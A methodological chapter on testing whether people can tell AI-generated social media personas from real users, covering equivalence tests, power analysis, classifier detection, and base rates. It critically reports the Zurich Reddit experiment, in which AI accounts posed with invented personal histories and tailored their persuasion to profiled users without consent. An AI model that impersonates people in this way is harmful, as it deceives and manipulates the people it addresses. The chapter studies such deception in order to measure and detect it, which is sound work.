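### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "at chance"

Suppose judges are right in 104 of 200 independent judgments, or 52 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 45 to 59 per cent, so the result is compatible with guessing, with a modest ability to spot the personas, and with a slight tendency to mistake personas and real users for each other. A paper might still report that people could not tell them apart, because the p-value is 0.57, far from significant.

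This mistake is also common outside tests of AI. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) cites a finding that about 38 per cent of articles with non-significant results in one psychology journal treated them as showing no effect. It is especially tempting in a persona study, where "people can't tell" is the headline result. If the true accuracy is 60 per cent, a study with only 50 independent judgments will fail to distinguish it from chance about three times in four. A researcher who wants her personas to look convincing can therefore get that result by running a small study.

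The null result in *Creating a digital poet* is compatible with a range of accuracies. The paper's model puts the chance of someone calling a poem human at 54 per cent for human poems and 52 per cent for AI ones. The odds ratio is 1.08, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.69 to 1.71. For a judge with no leaning towards either answer, that interval corresponds to an accuracy of between 45 and 57 per cent.

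### Testing for equivalence

No study can show that accuracy is exactly 50 per cent, because any sample could miss a small enough difference. Researchers can instead use an equivalence test to check whether accuracy lies within a band around 50, such as 45 to 55 per cent, which they choose beforehand. They run two one-sided tests, one for whether accuracy is above 45 per cent and the other for whether it is below 55 per cent. If both results are significant at the 5 per cent level, they can conclude that accuracy is inside the band. Equivalently, they can check that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval falls within it.

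If the true accuracy is exactly 50 per cent, the number of independent judgments needed for 80 per cent power is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 857.

The 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5 per cent tests. The 1.282 replaces the earlier 0.84 because the estimate can now be too high or too low, so each direction gets half of the 20 per cent risk of failure. A band of 40 to 60 per cent needs about 215 judgments, while 47 to 53 per cent needs about 2,380. With fewer than 271 judgments, the 90 per cent interval is wider than the 45 to 55 per cent band, so the test can't succeed even if exactly half the answers are right.

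A sample of 857 may also be too small. If the judges' true accuracy is 52 per cent, it is well inside the band, but a study of that size has only about a 54 per cent chance of showing this.

A significance test and an equivalence test together can give several results. Three-sided testing, which Isager explains in a tutorial, adds a check for whether the effect is clearly outside the band. The table treats all judgments as independent, so the real studies' intervals should be somewhat wider:

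| Result | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% of 200 (invented) | 45.1–58.9% | 46.2–57.8% | Undecided |
| 51% of 1,000 (invented) | 47.9–54.1% | 48.4–53.6% | Within the band, and not shown to differ from 50% |
| 53% of 3,000 (invented) | 51.2–54.8% | 51.5–54.5% | Better than guessing, but within the band |
| 53.9% of 3,360 (Dawkins and colleagues, fine-tuned tweets) | 52.2–55.6% | 52.5–55.3% | Better than guessing, and not shown to be within the band |
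| 61% of 1,205 (Bouleimen and colleagues) | 58.2–63.8% | 58.7–63.3% | Above the band |

### Justifying the band

The choice of equivalence band matters as much as the data, because almost any accuracy counts as equivalent to chance if the band is wide enough. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* describes several ways to choose the smallest effect that matters. For a persona study, the best way is to ask what people could do with a given ability to spot AI personas.

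An unbiased user with 55 per cent accuracy would suspect 55 per cent of generated accounts and 45 per cent of real ones. That difference is too small to help someone decide whether to trust a stranger, so 45 to 55 per cent is a reasonable band for a claim about individual users. But if 101 such users voted on each account and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 84 per cent of the time. A platform that pools user reports would therefore need a narrower band.

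Lakens suggests that, where theory and practice offer no guidance, researchers can use the smallest effect they could reliably detect with the sample their resources allow. The resulting equivalence band is based on what the study can detect, so it doesn't show whether an effect matters to anyone. Lakens also wants papers to state the band wherever they claim equivalence, including in the abstract, so that readers can disagree with it.

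### Estimating power by simulation

The formulas above become awkward when judges and accounts both vary and the analysis is a mixed model. The researcher can instead simulate the study. She writes a short program that creates judges and accounts that vary as much as she expects, generates right and wrong answers at an assumed true accuracy, and runs the planned analysis on them. She repeats this a thousand times, and if 800 of the simulated studies reach the right conclusion, the power is 80 per cent. *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* describes this approach for equivalence tests.

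The sample size a simulation recommends depends on its assumptions. The LinkedIn researchers based theirs on a pilot with 20 people, which suggested that readers would rate altered posts slightly higher. They estimated from the simulation that they would need 190 participants to detect such a difference in trustworthiness and 220 to detect it in transparency. They had 214, including the pilot, and found almost no difference in either. They acknowledge that 20 people were too few to estimate the variation precisely. A small pilot estimates the size of the effect even less reliably, so it is safer to plan for the smallest effect that would matter and to try several values for the spread between judges and between accounts.

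### Deciding the rules in advance

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. For a discrimination test, the plan should cover the main measure, the statistical model, the equivalence band, the number of judges and accounts, and the rules for leaving out data and for stopping. Researchers can still depart from the plan, but readers can see where they did. In their plan, Bouleimen and colleagues mistakenly predicted that people would do better against Llama, although the reasoning they gave beside it supported the opposite prediction. They disclosed the mistake in the paper.

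The plan should also specify how to count "don't know" answers. In the LinkedIn study, accuracy was 49 per cent when they were counted as wrong and 56.5 per cent when they were excluded. Three-quarters of the posts were altered, and participants who gave a verdict said "AI" 44 per cent of the time. Guessing at that rate would have been right about 47 per cent of the time, rather than 50, so 47 per cent is the chance level for the second figure.

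Exclusion rules can also favour one kind of answer. Dawkins and colleagues included two tweets that were obviously by AI, such as one beginning "As an AI assistant", and discarded all the answers of anyone who labelled either of them human. Someone clicking at random would pass a quarter of the time, and someone who answered "AI-generated" to everything would always pass. The rule removes careless people who favour "human" but keeps those who favour "AI-generated". Also including tweets that were obviously by humans would avoid this. The LinkedIn study used neutral instructions such as "select 1 – Strongly disagree" and excluded five people who failed them. It didn't exclude anyone for finishing quickly, because the researchers saw no principled cutoff for speed.

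Exclusions also reduce the sample, so researchers should recruit extra people. Bouleimen and colleagues needed 200 judges and expected a fifth to fail the attention checks, so they recruited 250.

A stopping rule determines when data collection ends. Suppose that judges are guessing, and a researcher tests the results after every 200 judgments up to 1,000, stopping as soon as they are significant. Her chance of a false positive is about 14 per cent instead of 5. She can keep it at 5 per cent by planning the five tests in advance and requiring a p-value below about 0.016 each time. Researchers may also face the opposite temptation, to stop while accuracy happens to be close to 50 per cent. The simplest protection against both is to fix the number of judges in advance and not look at accuracy until they have all finished.

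### A plan for the cycling accounts

Suppose the cycling researcher wants to know whether ordinary users can tell her generated accounts from real ones after reading fifty posts from each. She chooses a band of 45 to 55 per cent because she wants to know what one user can do alone. Reading fifty posts takes about three minutes, so she gives each judge ten accounts, five generated and five real, in random order.

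She assumes that judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 11 points and that accuracy varies between accounts of the same kind by 15 points. The variance of the overall accuracy is then approximately

0.034 / (number of judges) + 0.0225 / (number of accounts).

To have 80 per cent power to show equivalence when the truth is 50 per cent, this has to be no more than 0.00029, which is the variance that 857 independent judgments would give. Several combinations achieve it:

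| Accounts (half of them generated) | Judges needed |
|---|---|
| 77 or fewer | No number is enough |
| 80 | about 3,190 |
| 100 | about 510 |
| 120 | about 330 |
| 200 | about 190 |
| 400 | about 145 |

Increasing the number of accounts from 80 to 120 reduces the number of judges she needs by almost 2,900, while increasing it from 200 to 400 reduces it by only 45. She settles on 200 accounts and 190 judges. Each account will get nine or ten judgments, and the 1,900 judgments together will provide as much information as about 857 independent ones. If the true accuracy is 55 per cent, the study has about an 83 per cent chance of showing that people do better than guessing.

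She expects to exclude a fifth of the judges, so she recruits 240. Paying them all for half an hour at £9 an hour, the rate Bouleimen and colleagues paid, costs £1,080 before the recruitment site's fees. Finding 100 real cyclists who will let her use their posts is harder.

She first runs a pilot with other accounts to check the reading time and roughly estimate how much accuracy varies between accounts. If the standard deviation were 20 points instead of 15, she would need about 350 judges for the same 200 accounts. She then simulates the whole study with the mixed model she plans to use, and preregisters the study.

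If only ten real cyclists agree to take part, she will have twenty accounts, as in the test Anna took. At a standard deviation of 15 points, her 90 per cent interval would be ±5.5 points even with unlimited judges, which is too wide to fit inside her band. She could still learn whether people are very good at spotting her accounts, but she couldn't show that they are close to guessing.

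## What does a near-chance result show, and what does it not show?

Suppose that the cycling researcher carries out her plan and her 190 judges are right 51 per cent of the time. Her 90 per cent interval runs from about 48 to 54 per cent, inside her band of 45 to 55. She is tempted to write that AI can now simulate cyclists. To get there from her score, she has to accept five claims in turn:

1. These judges scored near chance.
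2. They cannot tell these accounts apart.
3. People in general cannot tell them apart.
4. The generated accounts are indistinguishable from real ones.
5. The personas behave like real users.

Her experiment directly supports only the first claim. Each later claim goes further than the one before it and needs evidence she may not have collected.

### From these judges to people in general

The equivalence test rules out more than a slight average ability, provided that the researcher has also checked for response bias and for a few skilled judges. But it measures how well the judges did, and they may have been capable of doing better. For instance, the judges in the tweet experiment by Dawkins and colleagues seem to have overlooked or distrusted the emojis that distinguished ordinary GPT-4o's tweets from human ones. A sentence of advice about the emojis might have raised their score considerably.

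The cycling researcher should therefore state the conditions along with the result. Her judges read fifty posts in about three minutes, without advice, software or a chance to ask the account a question, and did little better than guessing. That finding is useful, but it doesn't show that they would be unable to tell under other conditions.

Her result applies only to judges and accounts like those she sampled, not to people who edit chatbot prose all day or to personas from another model. It will also become outdated, but it isn't obvious whether accuracy will rise or fall, because newer models may write more convincingly while readers get more practice.

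### Indistinguishable to whom?

Two sets of accounts are indistinguishable only if nobody, using any method, can beat chance on examples they haven't seen. A chance-level score from human judges doesn't establish this, because their score is only a lower limit on the accuracy that is possible. With equal numbers of each kind, the highest possible accuracy is 50 per cent plus half the largest gap, in percentage points, between how often any feature or combination of features appears in the two sets. In the earlier example of single posts that differed only in how often they ended with a question, the highest possible accuracy is 55 per cent, even if every judge overlooks the questions and scores 50 per cent.

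A better test of whether AI writing can be told apart from human writing uses the best judge available, which may be a computer program. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) argue that human judges are a weak test of simulations because people overlook many signs of machine writing. They had nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reply to real messages in the style of particular users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. Eight were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the ninth was the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

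For each model, the researchers mixed the generated replies with an equal number of human messages. They trained a classifier based on BERT, a small language model from 2018, to separate the two, then measured its accuracy on messages that they had held back. When the prompt described the user but gave no examples of the user's writing, the classifier was right at least 85 per cent of the time for every model on every platform. The researchers then tried several ways to make the replies harder to detect:

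| Addition | Usual effect on the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A description of the user | None, or a slight rise |
| Ten of the user's own replies | Down 2 to 6 points |
| Relevant earlier posts by the user | Down 2 to 10 points |
| Fine-tuning on the platform's data | Mixed, with a rise for some models |
| Picking the least detectable of twenty replies | Down 5 to 10 points |

After all this, the classifier was still right about 70 to 80 per cent of the time. At 75 per cent accuracy, it flags generated replies 50 percentage points more often than human ones. The persona description, which is supposed to make a general model write like a particular person, did not make the text look more human, and neither did using the larger model.

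Some of that accuracy may come from the set-up, because the prompt asked for a single sentence while people had written as much as they liked. In a separate analysis, word count was among the more useful clues on Bluesky and Reddit. But toxicity and emotion, as well as length, still helped to separate AI replies from human ones after tuning. The models were also mostly small ones from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't show how easily software could recognise the strongest current models.

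On the other hand, the classifier was given only one reply at a time, and whole accounts should be easier for it to classify, as they were for Anna. If it classifies 75 per cent of replies correctly and its errors are independent, a majority vote over twenty replies from one account would be correct about 99 per cent of the time. The true figure would be lower, since some people sound like a chatbot in everything they post.

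Pagan and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the same replies, so their study can't show how far the software outperformed human readers. In a closer comparison by Dawkins and colleagues, people were right 53.9 per cent of the time on tweets from a fine-tuned GPT-4o, while a trained classifier was right 71.6 per cent of the time. Researchers who reported only the human score could easily have called those tweets indistinguishable from real ones.

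### What programs can recover

Software can sometimes identify which persona a model was playing. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, built a simulated social network whose users ran on five open-weight models. They took 43 personas from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rotated them among the models. A simple classifier using only words and short sequences of letters picked the right persona for a post or comment 32.6 per cent of the time, against 2.3 per cent by chance. It picked the right model 92 per cent of the time, against about 20 per cent by chance.

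When Roytburg and Ippolito averaged the posts for each combination of model and persona, the closest match was the same model with a different persona 92 per cent of the time. This shows that accounts can look different to a reader and still have a lot in common. If one model writes the posts of both a cheerful retired cyclist and a surly courier, someone who reads them separately might accept both as human without noticing what the posts have in common. The result doesn't show that anyone could tell these personas from people, because they were all AI agents and nobody compared their posts with human writing.

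A platform could look for groups of accounts with the same verbal habits, but it would also catch real people who polish their posts with the same language model. Coordinated behavior can be better evidence. Yang and Menczer found the 1,140 ChatGPT accounts they studied in 2023 because some had carelessly posted ChatGPT's refusals. The researchers searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase from those refusals, and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it. They checked 100 of these and judged that 76 were probably people sharing ChatGPT's output. Among the others, they noticed accounts that kept linking to the same three websites, and they followed those links to the rest of the botnet.

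The botnet's accounts were hard to identify one at a time but stood out as a group. Botometer detected almost none of them, and Yang and Menczer write that even experts could not easily have identified them by inspecting each one. But each account followed about 13 of the others, with little variation, whereas ordinary follower counts vary enormously. Any two of them were also about twelve times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts from a comparison group with a shared interest in AI. The botnet would therefore have been detectable even if judges who saw the accounts one at a time had scored exactly 50 per cent.

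More recent software combines the two sorts of evidence. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses an account's text, its profile and the order in which it posted, replied and reposted. It measures how far that sequence compresses, because repetitive behaviour compresses well. It reports accuracies of 98.46 and 97.50 per cent on two public datasets, one of them built around the 2023 botnet. Accuracy would probably be lower in everyday use. The human accounts in the botnet dataset came from older collections, with tweets from years before ChatGPT, while the bots were promoting cryptocurrency in 2023. A program could tell many of the bots from the humans by date or topic.

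### From looking real to acting real

Even if no program could tell the generated posts from real ones, the personas might not act like real users. The posts don't show whom each persona would follow, what it would ignore, or how it would react if the platform changed its feed.

Simulation researchers call the relevant standard operational validity, meaning that a model's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, the published version of their review, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) applied this standard to 35 studies of societies of language-model agents. Twenty-two studies used subjective assessments as their main evidence, such as asking raters whether the agents seemed believable, and 15 of those relied on such assessments alone. In the worst cases, researchers asked a language model whether its own output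 was plausible.

Part of the objection is that a natural writing style is poor evidence that agents share posts and form ties as people do. Someone who simulates a feed algorithm needs agents that do both. The agents in OASIS, one of the simulations in the review, reproduced Reddit's herd effect, in which an early like or dislike sways later votes. But according to Larooij and Törnberg, they followed the herd more than people do. Judges who read only the agents' comments could not have noticed this difference.

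Comparing a simulation with well-known social patterns is not always a safe alternative, because the model was probably trained on the research that describes those patterns. If simulated users split into echo chambers, they may be reproducing a published finding. In that case, the simulation is not evidence of what would happen under conditions that nobody has studied.

The choice of model can also change the outcome. In Roytburg and Ippolito's simulated network, the same persona received an average of 11.5 comments per post when gpt-oss-20b played it and 8.9 when Magistral-Small did. With four models in the network, the model accounted for 31.7 per cent of the variation in comments per post and the persona for 5.6 per cent. Even if judges had scored 50 per cent on both models' posts, that would not prove that both simulations behaved realistically, because they would still differ in how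 much attention the same persona gets.

A more direct check is to predict what a particular person did and compare the prediction with the record. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* gave three small models up to 29 of a user's earlier replies, each with the message that prompted it, and had them write the user's next reply. The study tested 650 users in each of three languages. It compared the meanings of the predicted and real replies using software that turns each text into a list of numbers, treats the list as a direction, and measures the distance between the two directions, from 0 for the same to 2 for opposite.

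One message in the study complained about another meeting that could have been an email. The real user had answered "Story of my life." A model wrote "That is annoying" before fine-tuning and "You should be grateful you have a job" afterward. A judge could believe a person wrote any of the three replies. Only the comparison with the real reply shows that the fine-tuned model got this user's attitude wrong.

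That example isn't typical, since fine-tuning improved the average match in English. In Luxembourgish, however, it made the replies look more authentic but moved them further from what users had meant. Before fine-tuning, one model, Ministral, wrote replies about three times as long as the real ones. Afterwards its replies were only 8 per cent too long, but their average distance from the real replies had risen from 0.583 to 0.597. The other two models showed the same pattern, with somewhat larger rises in distance.

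These scores need a human baseline too. The user who wrote "Story of my life" might have written something else on another day, so even a perfect simulation of that person would often miss the exact reply. A researcher could ask people to answer the same message twice, weeks apart, and use the distance between their two answers as the baseline. Without that baseline, a distance of 0.4 is useful for comparing models but doesn't show whether any of them is good enough.

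Pagan and colleagues also compared the meaning of generated and real replies, and they describe a trade-off between sounding human and staying faithful to what the person said. The prompts that made Reddit replies hardest to detect lowered their typical similarity to the real ones from 0.25 to 0.20, on a scale where 1 means the closest match. But within batches of twenty generated replies, the least detectable reply was also the most faithful 5 to 10 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent expected by chance. The two qualities therefore look closer to unrelated than opposed within a batch, and in either case a researcher can't use a measure of one as a measure of the other.

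Individually convincing personas can still form an unrealistic population, as in the example of the cyclists who all supported compulsory helmets. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes methods for validating simulated participants as still at an early stage, and cites reviews reporting that language-model agents drift towards a generic average.

### When looking real is enough

Human judges are the right test for questions about perception. Larooij and Törnberg want researchers to match the validation to the purpose, which supports using a discrimination test for these questions and limits its use for others. If an account persuades a pensioner to send money, a classifier that would have detected the account helps him only if someone was running the classifier and acted on the result.

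The same is true of material for experiments. Suppose a psychologist has a model write an online discussion to test whether hostile replies discourage people from joining in. Her participants have to believe that other people wrote it, but the invented users don't need to post at realistic hours or vote like the public, and it doesn't matter if software can recognise the text. A test with judges like her participants is the appropriate check.

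A paired task may even be stricter than she needs, because her participants won't see a genuine discussion beside the invented one, and nobody will have told them to look for a fake. Judges might therefore pick out the fake even though the material would work well in her experiment. She could instead ask participants afterwards whether anything had seemed odd, before she mentions AI.

To deceive people, a fake account has to pass as a real user, get past the platform's filters, find an audience and persuade it of something. A near-chance score is good evidence that readers would have trouble telling the account from a real user's under the conditions of the test. The other steps have to be studied separately.

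### Turing's 70 per cent

Studies of this kind sometimes take a pass mark from Turing's 1950 paper. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He did not propose that a machine that fulfilled this forecast should count as indistinguishable from a person, or as intelligent.

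People nevertheless treated the forecast as a rule that a machine passes the test if it fools 30 per cent of judges. In 2014, the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test by convincing 33 per cent of its judges that it was human.

An interrogator who is right 70 per cent of the time has clearly noticed some difference between the AI and the human. In a paired task, that score corresponds to a d′ of about 0.74, close to Anna's 0.78, and guessing would be very unlikely to produce it over 200 independent judgments.

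The 30 per cent rule makes even less sense when judges label accounts one at a time, because the share they call human depends on how suspicious they are. In the experiment by Rossi and colleagues, judges called about 80 per cent of all profiles human. A profile that only 30 per cent of them called human would have passed under this rule, even though it would have been the most suspected in the test.

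Turing's actual comparison, with a human impostor, would be more useful. A researcher could ask a teacher from Kent to post as the retired bus driver from Leeds, and see whether judges catch her more or less often than they catch the model. Propagandists could hire people to run fake accounts before language models existed, so if judges miss the teacher as often as they miss the model, the model mainly makes deception cheaper.

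### Scores clearly above or below chance

A score near chance can't prove that generated accounts are indistinguishable from real ones, however many judges fail to tell them apart. A score well above chance does show that people can distinguish the accounts in that test, as when judges are reliably right 61 per cent of the time.

However, the score doesn't show what the judges noticed. It may result from poor matching, or from a writing habit, such as odd punctuation, that doesn't affect a simulation's predictions.

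Scores well below chance also show that judges can see a difference, but that they misread it. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, interrogators talked to a person and a machine and chose which was the human. When the machine was GPT-4.5 instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, they judged it to be the human 73 per cent of the time, so they were right in only 27 per cent of cases.

If judges pick personas as human more often than they pick real users, that is worse than guessing for a user who might be deceived, because the user would tend to trust the machine over the person. It should also worry anyone who wants to simulate people, because the personas probably match a popular idea of how people write, and the real users in the test evidently don't.

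A low score can also come from an uneven mix of accounts, as in the Notre Dame experiment on Mastodon, or from badly matched behaviour, so readers should rule out both before interpreting it in this way.

### When nobody has warned the readers

Almost all these experiments tell judges that some of the accounts are fake. The best-known exception took place on Reddit, and its subjects had not agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team used AI-powered accounts to argue with people on r/changemyview, a forum with almost four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. They award a "delta" to commenters who persuade them.

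The team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a system in which language models drafted sixteen replies to a post and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. In one version, a model first predicted the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, so that the reply could appeal to that person. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content. The accounts usually waited about 15 minutes before replying, as a person might.

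Some accounts also used invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments from accounts claiming to be a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The experiment's accounts posted more than 1,700 comments in all.

Between 9 and 18 per cent of the comments the team analysed earned a delta, depending on the version of the system, compared with 3 per cent of ordinary users' comments. The team also reported that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the system's comments, and took this as confirmation that people find AI-generated text hard to recognise.

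The lack of accusations suggests that members didn't detect the accounts, but it doesn't measure detection, because nobody asked members what they thought. A member who suspected an account could have scrolled past, downvoted the comment or complained in private. And if members rarely accused anyone of being a bot, the lack of accusations shows little about how human these accounts seemed. To check this, the team could have counted how often members accused other commenters over the same months, which would have given a rough false alarm rate.

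Many users may have had little chance to notice the AI accounts. According to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, Reddit's spam filters shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, which means the accounts could keep posting but other people could no longer see their comments. If the filters acted early, many of the users who raised no suspicions never saw the comments.

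In the shadowbans, software also reacted to accounts that readers apparently accepted. But spam filters may respond to an account's age or posting pattern, so they may not have recognised the writing as AI-generated. The shadowbans didn't reveal the experiment either. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* quotes Reddit's chief legal officer as saying that neither the moderators nor the company had known about it in advance.

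Few researchers will be able to repeat the study. The AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces a statement in which the moderators wrote that the forum doesn't allow undisclosed AI content and that they would have refused permission. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

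A researcher can get some of the same realism with consent. She could recruit people for a study of how they read social media, show them a feed with a few generated accounts, and record how many people mention AI without prompting. She would then ask them directly whether any accounts were AI-generated, explain the study's purpose and let them withdraw their data. She could also warn half the participants at the start and compare the two groups to measure how much the warning improves detection. Participants would still know they were in a study, but the unwarned group wouldn't know what to look for.

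### When fakes are rare

Most tests use equal numbers of real and generated accounts, but a platform almost certainly has far more real ones, so an accusation is much less likely to be right there than in a test. Suppose that 5 per cent of accounts are generated, and a user has a hit rate of 60 per cent and a false alarm rate of 40 per cent. Out of 1,000 accounts, 50 are generated, and she correctly accuses 30 of them. She also accuses 380 of the 950 real accounts. Only 30 of her 410 accusations are right, or about 7 per cent.

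In general, if *p* is the share of accounts that are generated,

share of accusations that are right = *p* × hit rate / [*p* × hit rate + (1 − *p*) × false alarm rate].

A user might be 60 per cent accurate both in a balanced test and on a platform where 5 per cent of accounts are generated. On that platform, an account she suspects has only a 7 per cent chance of being generated. Her suspicion is therefore too weak to justify reporting the account, let alone publicly calling it fake.

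The table compares her with a much better judge, who has the hit rate and false alarm rate that the five experts in the study by Russell and colleagues achieved on news articles:

| Share of accounts that are generated | Right accusations: 60% hits, 40% false alarms | Right accusations: 93% hits, 3% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 97% |
| 20% | 27% | 89% |
| 5% | 7% | 62% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 24% |

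If 5 per cent of accounts were AI-generated, even someone as skilled as the experts would be wrong about more than a third of the accounts that person labelled as AI-generated.

The 5 per cent is an assumption, because nobody knows the true share of AI-generated accounts. Wang, Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that 9 to 15 per cent of active Twitter accounts behave like bots, but it predates ChatGPT and covers all kinds of automated accounts. If 15 per cent of accounts were AI-generated, about 21 per cent of the first user's accusations would be right.

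Detection software has the same problem. Yang and Menczer built a detector from OpenAI's tool for recognising AI text, and it worked fairly well on a dataset with equal numbers of botnet and human accounts. When they ran it on 1,986 accounts from a random sample of tweets, it flagged 815 (41 per cent). They examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, and only a few looked suspicious. Many of the others had scored highly because they had posted only one or two very short tweets, such as "thank you" or "amen".
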